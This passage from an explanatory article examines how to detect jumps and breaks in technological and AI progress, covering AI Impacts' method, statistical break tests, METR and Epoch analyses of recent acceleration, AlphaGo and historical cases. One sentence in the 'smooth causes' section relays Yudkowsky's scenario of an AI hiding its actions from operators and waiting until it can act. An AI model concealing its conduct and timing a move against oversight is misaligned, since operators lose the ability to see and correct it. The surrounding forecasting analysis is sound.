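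The first choice excludes metrics contrived to contain a jump. AI Impacts' example is the amount of seltzer delivered each week to one researcher's street, which jumped after her household found a cheap shop. AI Impacts' earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also excludes metrics that start at zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new make would count as infinitely many years early.

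Preferring exponential curves makes the method more cautious. When a metric is rising, an exponential always gives a smaller jump than a straight line through the same first and last values. The defence of the average rate is less convincing for short trends, because one unusual value at either end can change the rate greatly.

These choices probably matter little for the very largest jumps. Katja Grace, who described the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected many small errors in the data. She would not have been surprised if more checking changed the list of ten events by one or two, but a gain or loss of more than three would have surprised her. Small jumps are more sensitive to them. AI Impacts' earlier page put the chess jump at a bit over five years, and its later page put it at four. That difference is more than a year, while jumps in AI now often amount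 to only a few months.

### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

Under the third-point rule, the first results of a faster period are compared with the old, slower rate, so a change of slope can count as a discontinuity even if the metric never jumps. For example, a metric might rise by 2 units a year for ten years and then by 40 units a year. With yearly measurements, the first value of the new period shows 20 years of progress at the old rate in one year, a 19-year discontinuity. With monthly measurements, no single value is as much as two years early.

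According to AI Impacts, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164 at about the time of the first jet-propelled cars. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the average rate across all records. But when AI Impacts divided the history into several straight trends, it found four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate.

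Grace noticed that jumps and changes in growth rate usually coincided. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress is likely. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, and part of the link may come from how the method handles a change of slope. Some jumps were also not followed by fast progress. For example, other shipbuilders took decades to match the Great Eastern.

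*Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The model came out in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and scored about 8 points higher. Such a gain had previously taken about six months, or 8.6 months using Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up. Subtracting the two months that had passed, as AI Impacts does, gives a jump of 4 to 6.6 months.

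Nine days later, Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so its score couldn't be used to measure how fast the best models were improving, or to establish that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump. Under the third-point rule, an analyst in April would have kept the old rate and waited for more results. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the old rate would soon have been too slow.

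## Statistical tests for breaks in AI capability curves

AI Impacts waits for a third fast result before it accepts that a trend has sped up. Statistical break tests are more formal. They check whether adding a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted trend changes its level or slope, improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Comparing one line with two

The analyst first fits one straight line to all the data and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line. The analyst then splits the data at some date, fits a separate line to each part and adds up the squared distances again. The second total can't be larger than the first, because the two lines can always copy the single line. The online post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* set out to check whether two lines fitted METR's data better than one, and a commenter made this point in response, adding that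 an extra parameter can always remove the error on the last entry. A useful test therefore has to allow for the added flexibility of two lines.

The standard test for a date chosen in advance is named after the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960:

F = [(S1 − S2) / k] / [S2 / (n − 2k)]

Here S1 is the squared error around one line, S2 is the combined squared error around two lines, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of parameters in each line, which is two. Suppose that twelve AI models have a squared error of 60 around one line and 30 around two. F is then ((60 − 30)/2) / (30/8), or 4. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would still reach 4 about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% cut-off even though using two lines halves the error.

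Analysts can also charge each model for its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this as follows, with lower values being better:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

S is the squared error and p is the number of parameters. In the same example, one line has a BIC of 24.3 and two lines have a BIC of 20.9, or 23.4 if the break date counts as a fifth parameter. Lower is better, so two lines are the better model by BIC in both cases, although the Chow test doesn't reject a single line. With a dozen data points, whether a break is found can depend on the choice of test.

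Both calculations treat the points as independent evidence, but AI models often aren't independent, since models from one company share methods, data and sometimes a base model. If several related models do unusually well for the same reason, an analyst who counts them separately will be too confident that the trend has broken.

### Searching for the date

The Chow test's stated false-alarm rate holds only if the break date comes from outside the data. In practice, people often notice a bend in a graph and test for a break there, which raises the risk of a false alarm because they have in effect searched many dates. Testing ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would give a 40% risk of at least one. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but the risk is still well above 5%.

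Econometricians correct for this by comparing the largest F across candidate dates with a higher threshold. In a standard case with two parameters, a large sample and a search over the middle 70% of dates, the 5% threshold rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9. Data with a trend need different thresholds, but the correction works the same way.

In the 1990s, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the best-known method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that leave the smallest total error. It then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than a search through random data would. The breaks divide the data into segments, and each segment must contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%, so the method can't detect a break just before the newest model, which is usually the break in dispute.

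### A jump in level or a change in slope

A trend can break in two ways, and one equation can describe both:

y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

T is the break date, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The number c is the size of a jump in level, after which progress continues at the old rate. The number d is the size of a change in slope, which makes progress faster or slower after T.

The first result after a break reveals only the sum c + d × (t − T), and many combinations of c and d give the same sum. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 100. Six months later a new model scores 110 instead of the expected 105:

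| Months later | Old trend | Jump of 5 points | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| 12 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 18 | 115 | 120 | 130 |

The two explanations match exactly at six months and differ by 5 points at twelve months, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. For example, GPT-5.2's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 152, with an interval from 149 to 157.

A single result may not show that there was a break. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's time horizon, a measure of task length like the one AISI uses for hacking. The model was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error, and it looked about on trend at 80%.

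### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Break tests need a long series, but most AI benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Early models score close to zero, and a few years or even months later the best models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

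score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α is larger for benchmarks whose tasks are all of similar difficulty. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

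The formula also shows why a single benchmark can misrepresent a trend. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Four successive one-unit increases in capability raise the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so equal gains in capability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. A break test on those scores could detect a slowdown caused entirely by the benchmark.

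The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the old WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its α to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

A combined index still depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The index also reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A company that concentrates on skills the index covers well can therefore appear to accelerate more than it has.

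Ho and colleagues also tested how well their scale could detect an acceleration. They simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in speed. A program searched for the best breakpoint and raised an alarm if the slope after it was sufficiently larger than the slope before. With realistic noise, the program detected the acceleration within two to three months. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions.

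So an alarm from this method is at most 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely if progress has accelerated as if it hasn't. An analyst who thought an acceleration 20% likely before the alarm should think it no more than about 40% likely after it. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which people should then investigate in other ways.

### The acceleration of 2024

On real data, the same program found a break in April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues required for an alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes essentially the same result as a 90% acceleration, and also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations are relative to a straight line through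 the earlier results.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tried a more demanding test. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with one break and a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to only the data up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve with too many parameters tends to do badly on this test because it fits noise in the earlier data.

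On three of the four measures, the best predictions overall came from using one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in level and a slope two to three times as steep. The acceleration still appeared under several ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in daily values between releases so that a company couldn't appear to speed up merely by releasing models more often.

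The test found no acceleration in the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break. Still, the other three measures were mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. The 2024 acceleration is well established for those subjects but much less so for others.

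The size of an acceleration also depends on which tasks researchers use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for some newer ones went up. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent speed-up relative to the long-run trend was therefore much bigger with the new tasks than with the old ones, although the models were largely the same.

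### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of a straight line through results since early 2025, but this is not a test for a break. Much of the lead came from four benchmarks, including the new ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked more alike than they were because scores were already near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them, and because some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

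Mythos Preview was above this line even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, but that conclusion is less certain with other reference trends. As the dispute over Naam's analysis showed, it matters whether the trend covers one company or all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was not a break after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself. The result could therefore be on trend for a model of that size and still be ahead of the trend for its date.

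Mythos Preview also can't show whether the level or the slope of the capability curve changed. Claude Mythos 5 followed two months later and was only modestly better at hacking. That fits a one-off jump slightly better than a much steeper trend, but two months is too short to tell.

### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

METR had more data for its study of Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026, interviewed employees and saw results from unreleased models. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

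Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is barely an acceleration and lies outside the 95% interval, so the interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty about method. Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

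People also disagreed about whether the level or the slope had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate could fit the public models alone. He thought the unreleased models ruled this out, because they continued to improve faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well, which still implies an acceleration, but a smaller one. dprkay also suspected that some of the unreleased models were different versions of public ones. If so, they add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

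The result changes more when each company's best models are measured separately, as the blogger nostalgebraist did in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, this looked like an acceleration of the whole industry. Anthropic's rate didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the industry's original rate never quadrupled. Nostalgebraist suspected that large-scale training of reasoning models caused both speed-ups, and that Anthropic simply benefited from it later.

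A break test can show that Anthropic sped up, but it can't distinguish between help from AI and a training method that arrived a year late. The distinction matters because METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and the two causes suggest different futures. A delayed method gives a company one boost, while AI that helps build better AI could keep accelerating progress.

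Outsiders can't settle the question with the published data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can redraw the lines through the published scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check how much the removed evidence supports METR's wider conclusions.

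The answer matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

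The largest recent break is in pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't involve solving tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they score the model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. This score, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average surprisal in natural-logarithm units instead of bits, and lower is better.

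Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the data, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% more probability, as a geometric mean, compared with a yearly gain of about 2% at the old rate.

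Here the reference is again the company's earlier progress, but there is also a theoretical one. Scaling laws are formulas, based on many training runs, for how loss falls as developers use more computing power. A common form is:

loss = E + A / compute^α

E is the minimum loss, which no amount of computing power can get below. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would therefore suggest a slowdown. The acceleration is even more striking against this forecast than against a straight line.

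But the forecast assumes steady growth in computing power, and OpenAI may have used much more of it in 2026. Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That could show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had only done bigger training runs.

The flat period before the break also makes the ratio larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to two years in which OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining. When OpenAI solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. gw called this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and thought METR should have included it.

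If gw is right, the old slope is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have achieved without the failure, and much of the factor of seven reflects catching up. On METR's two lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026, more than it fell from 2022 to February 2026. A fairer comparison would use the rate of progress before the problems began, but the flat stretch starts with GPT-4, and the data include almost nothing earlier.

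The measurements are also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for that. OpenAI acknowledged that the text sample used for the test was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible. Because the sample comes from OpenAI's own codebase, outsiders can't repeat the test or run it on another company's models.

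The break also doesn't carry over to other measures of capability. When Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he emphasised that loss describes a model before the later stage of training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed most of the progress that Epoch AI's index recorded in 2024 and 2025.

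In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss data break their trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes as it works on a task. Their note had received less review than METR's usual reports.

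## Jumps that were foreseeable and surprises without a jump

Statistical tests can find a break in a curve, but they don't show whether anyone expected it. A jump can be expected or unexpected, and so can ordinary progress. All four combinations have happened. In this table, a large jump is one worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, as in AI Impacts' study of past technologies:

| | Expected or foreseeable | Surprising |
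|---|---|---|
| Large jump | First intercontinental missile, 1957 (about 500 years ahead) | Second record-breaking cuprate superconductor, 1987 (140 years ahead) |
| No large jump | Chess programs, 1985 to 2007 (about 50 Elo points a year) | First cuprate superconductor, 1986 (26 years ahead) |

Surprise is therefore not necessary for a discontinuity, because people could have predicted the missile's speed. It also doesn't guarantee a large one, because the first cuprate contradicted the accepted theory but didn't raise the record very far.

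Chess had neither a jump nor a surprise. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that better hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said he did not remember anyone saying that the chess trend was breaking upwards or that there was a surprise.

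### Crossing a threshold

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Liners had gradually become faster over about eighty years, and in 1909 the record was an average of about 30 miles per hour. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber, averaging about 122 miles per hour, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

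The transatlantic speed record could jump without any sudden increase in the speed of aircraft. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Had it been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years aircraft became faster without affecting the record. When they could fly far enough to cross the ocean, the record rose by all of that improvement at once.

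Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the fastest ship gains 0.25 knots a year and the fastest aircraft gains 5 knots a year, while the range of aircraft doubles every four years:

| Year | Ship speed (knots) | Aircraft speed (knots) | Aircraft range (miles) | Fastest crossing (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30 | 100 | 25 |
| 8 | 27 | 70 | 400 | 27 |
| 12 | 28 | 90 | 800 | 28 |
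| 16 | 29 | 110 | 1,600 | 110 |

In year 16 the record is 81 knots above the best ship. That jump is equal to 324 years of progress at the ships' rate, although aircraft speed and range both stayed on their own trends. The wait for enough range to cross made the jump bigger, because aircraft kept getting faster in the meantime. If range had doubled every two years, aircraft would have crossed in year 8 at 70 knots, and the jump would have been only 172 years.

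A forecaster in year 8 who extrapolated only the record would predict 29 knots for year 16. One who also followed aircraft would see that aircraft range needed to double twice more, which would take eight years, and would predict 110 knots.

People expected the real flight. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it, and many competitors prepared to fly as soon as the First World War was over. These preparations show that people thought the crossing was within reach, although they are not a dated probability forecast.

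For the first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, physics made the jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and follows the path of a thrown ball, so its speed determines how far it can go. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest possible range is:

range = v² / g

Here v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020), the missile would have been less than 100 years ahead of the trend only if its horizontal speed had been below 2,314 knots. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, that is 3,269 knots along its path, or about 1,680 metres per second. The formula gives a range of less than 300 kilometres, so a missile that slow would have fallen into the sea.

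AI Impacts thinks the R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, which is roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. Its designers had initially planned for 13,000 knots, so the speed can't have surprised them. Outsiders could also have predicted the jump if they had noticed that rockets were improving faster than aircraft and had worked out the speed needed for intercontinental range.

In these two cases, someone watching the right trends would have seen the jump coming. That isn't evidence that many people were watching them, and the right trends are much easier to pick afterwards.

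### The first cuprate superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose gradually to just under 30 kelvins, and the leading theory seemed to put the upper limit at about 30. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked at 35 kelvins. It was a cuprate, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, though people had expected an alloy.

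AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates that this result came 26 years early, meaning the old trend would have reached 35 kelvins in about 2012. Someone who extended the trend would have expected the result eventually, but someone who trusted the theory would have thought it close to impossible at any date. The surprisal was enormous for the second person, even though the new material beat the supposed limit by only 5 kelvins.

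The large jump came a year later, when another cuprate reached 93 kelvins. The extra 58 kelvins equalled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvins a year. Compared with a forecast made in 1985 from the accepted theory, this was a huge surprise. Physicists who had followed the news in 1986 had much less reason to be surprised, because that year's small advance had already shown them that the theory's limit was wrong.

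The first cuprate superconductor, a 26-year jump, still passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. AlexNet, the image-labelling network, does not pass it, but Christiano, in the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, called early deep learning systems, especially AlexNet, "giant fast changes in people's views".

### What experts expected of AlphaGo

AlphaGo is harder to place in the table. In October 2015 this Google DeepMind program beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, five games to none. No program had ever beaten a professional at the full-sized game without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the victory as a feat that people had thought was "at least a decade away".

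Yudkowsky responded in January 2016 that, as the researchers had observed, this was a break of "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He took it as a sign that powerful AI might arrive soon and as evidence that progress doesn't always follow a smooth exponential curve. But Silver and colleagues had written about what people believed, and Yudkowsky turned their remark into a claim about the trend.

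The remark has weak support even as a report of beliefs. Silver and colleagues cite three publications for it. Two are from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" would have been right, and the third is a 2014 article in *Wired*.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go. Rémi Coulom, who designed the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that superhuman Go was about a decade off. But Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take at most five years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so a new extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, though Brundage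 doubted it would have been ten years away.

AlphaGo therefore surprised Coulom much more than it surprised Bowling. Nobody can calculate in bits how much it surprised experts in general, because nobody had collected their probabilities beforehand.

### How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware

Brundage argued that much of the apparent leap came from greater resources. Silver and colleagues had tested AlphaGo with different numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs) and of GPUs, chips that run neural networks quickly. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in their tournament, had an Elo rating of 1929. A lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of games, or about one amateur rank. The last column below divides AlphaGo's lead by 200 points a year, which is Christiano's estimate of the earlier rate of progress:

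| CPUs | GPUs | AlphaGo's Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 | 1008 | 5.0 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1211 | 6.1 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1239 | 6.2 |

The comparison is rough because AlphaGo had two seconds per move in the hardware tests and Crazy Stone had five in the tournament. Still, the version of AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs. The version that beat Fan Hui had 176 GPUs. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

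He also pointed to the size of the team. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, whereas Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo on a large set of human games.

Brundage's hardware argument depends heavily on the version of AlphaGo with one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised its rating by 557 points, more than the next 278 GPUs combined. A single GPU was probably a bottleneck for a program built around neural networks, and two GPUs were not a massive investment. With two, AlphaGo was already about four years ahead. A Facebook program that could use 64 GPUs, though with fewer CPUs than AlphaGo, had reached only the fifth amateur rank, one below Crazy Stone.

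The contributions of hardware and method also can't be separated cleanly. On a machine with eight GPUs, adding the value network, which estimates who is winning, raised AlphaGo's score from 2416 to 2890, so that gain of 474 points came from a better method. But Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, and the gain from adding GPUs depended on having neural networks to run, so that gain was due partly to the hardware and partly to the networks.

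The hardware results helped with prediction. Brundage extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of thought per move and got a rating near that of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo beat Lee later that month, although DeepMind had also improved the program in the meantime.

### Christiano's estimate of the jump

In the 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano started from Grace's finding that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap that roughly matches one amateur rank. The best programs of 2012 were at the fourth or fifth amateur rank. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power. By this count, AlphaGo was about on trend.

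He thought the count was unfair to AlphaGo, which was a prototype and still improving fast. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and reached an Elo rating of 5185. Christiano, who called it AlphaZero, first put it six years ahead of schedule, then said he would grant about five.

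Yudkowsky distrusted the use of stones. He worried that someone had looked back and searched for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano explained that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and Yudkowsky accepted this. But when Christiano redid the calculation directly in Elo, the jump grew. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012:

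3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He deducted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later note he gave ten years as his best guess. If the comparison instead starts with the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, the same formula gives about 14 years before any deductions.

The hardware AlphaGo played on can't explain these later gains. Silver and colleagues report that the version that beat Fan Hui scored 3144 on 176 GPUs, while AlphaGo Zero scored 5185 on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points. But DeepMind also had AlphaGo Zero play 29 million games against itself over 40 days, so it may have shifted computation from playing to training.

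Yudkowsky's figure of at least a decade was therefore too high for the program he was writing about, which was about six years ahead before any adjustment. His figure was close to Christiano's estimate for the program that followed about two years later.

The dispute about hindsight has continued. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes AlphaGo's defeat of Lee as a shock to the world, even though researchers can plot graphs of steady improvement afterwards. Grace published her Go trend in 2013, before the match. But Christiano chose his baseline and his deductions knowing the result, and his estimates ranged from five to eleven years.

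### Adjusting for inputs

Without an adjustment for inputs, the claim being tested is that the best Go program was much stronger than people should have expected by that date. The adjustment changes this to the claim that the program was much stronger than people should have expected from a team of that size with that much data and hardware. This second claim can be false even if the first is true.

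Brundage recommends tracking the best result from a small team with little computing power separately from the best result with vast resources. Comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two. He adds that "breakthroughs" will seem more surprising than they should until people regularly forecast progress for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Such a forecast was possible for Go, since experts on game AI had generally agreed about a year before AlphaGo was announced that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

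The adjusted claim is more useful for judging whether a similar jump is likely elsewhere. Christiano argued that Go programs could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in them. A field where companies already spend heavily has less room for a sudden increase. AI Impacts similarly argues that if extra hardware produced unusually large gains, developers would probably be using enormous amounts of it long before they reached human-level AI.

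But a jump caused by investment is still a jump for the people it affects. Fan Hui's chances against AlphaGo were the same whether or not it was on trend for its budget. Investment can also rise abruptly, for reasons outsiders don't see. In an exchange a week earlier, Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed whether a slightly weaker AI always comes before a very powerful one. Yudkowsky said it might, but that the weaker one might not be the system whose exciting results lead a company's board to "go all in" and spend $100 million scaling it up. Anyone who adjusts for inputs then has to forecast the board's decision, which may be harder than forecasting the technology.

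Christiano thinks the atomic bomb is the most that such decisions could plausibly achieve. Building it took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that every process has some continuous step, but that the world can still change abruptly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, meaning that its chain reaction could sustain itself, there was a reactor that was almost critical. It was a precursor, but it produced nowhere near as much power.

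If Anyone Builds It explains this with the neutron multiplication factor, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces on average. If the factor is 0.99, a million neutrons fall to about 43 after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium raises the factor smoothly from one value to the other.

Yudkowsky expects similar thresholds in AI. He says a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, while one certain it could hide everything could act. He also points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of humans' impact on the world.

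Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans powerful. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. He also argues that inventions usually start small. The Wright brothers' aeroplane crossed a threshold when it flew, but people had to improve it a lot before it mattered. By then aviation was becoming an industry, where big jumps are rarer. AI Impacts adds that a new technology with a large effect should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It considers large jumps in such measures rare.

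Yudkowsky answers that nobody has shown that AI must pass through useful intermediate stages. He told Christiano that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from coal or nuclear weapons. Christiano objected that this view came with no short-term predictions that anyone could check. METR's later guess that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration by 2026 fits the gradualist view, because AI was speeding up AI research before it could do all of that research alone, but it doesn't rule out a later threshold.

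The Atlantic flight fits parts of both views. Aircraft that could fly only half the distance were already useful in war, yet they added nothing to the transatlantic record. People could predict when an aircraft would make the crossing because they knew how wide the ocean was. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that nobody knows where the similar thresholds for AI are, or how close today's systems are to them. If so, forecasters can't predict when the jump will come, even from a perfectly smooth trend.

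## How forecasting tournaments did on AI milestones

Forecasting tournaments record people's expectations before anyone knows the outcome, which nobody had done for AlphaGo. Since 2021, several tournaments have included questions about AI, and enough of these have resolved to compare the forecasts with the results.

### The MATH and MMLU contests

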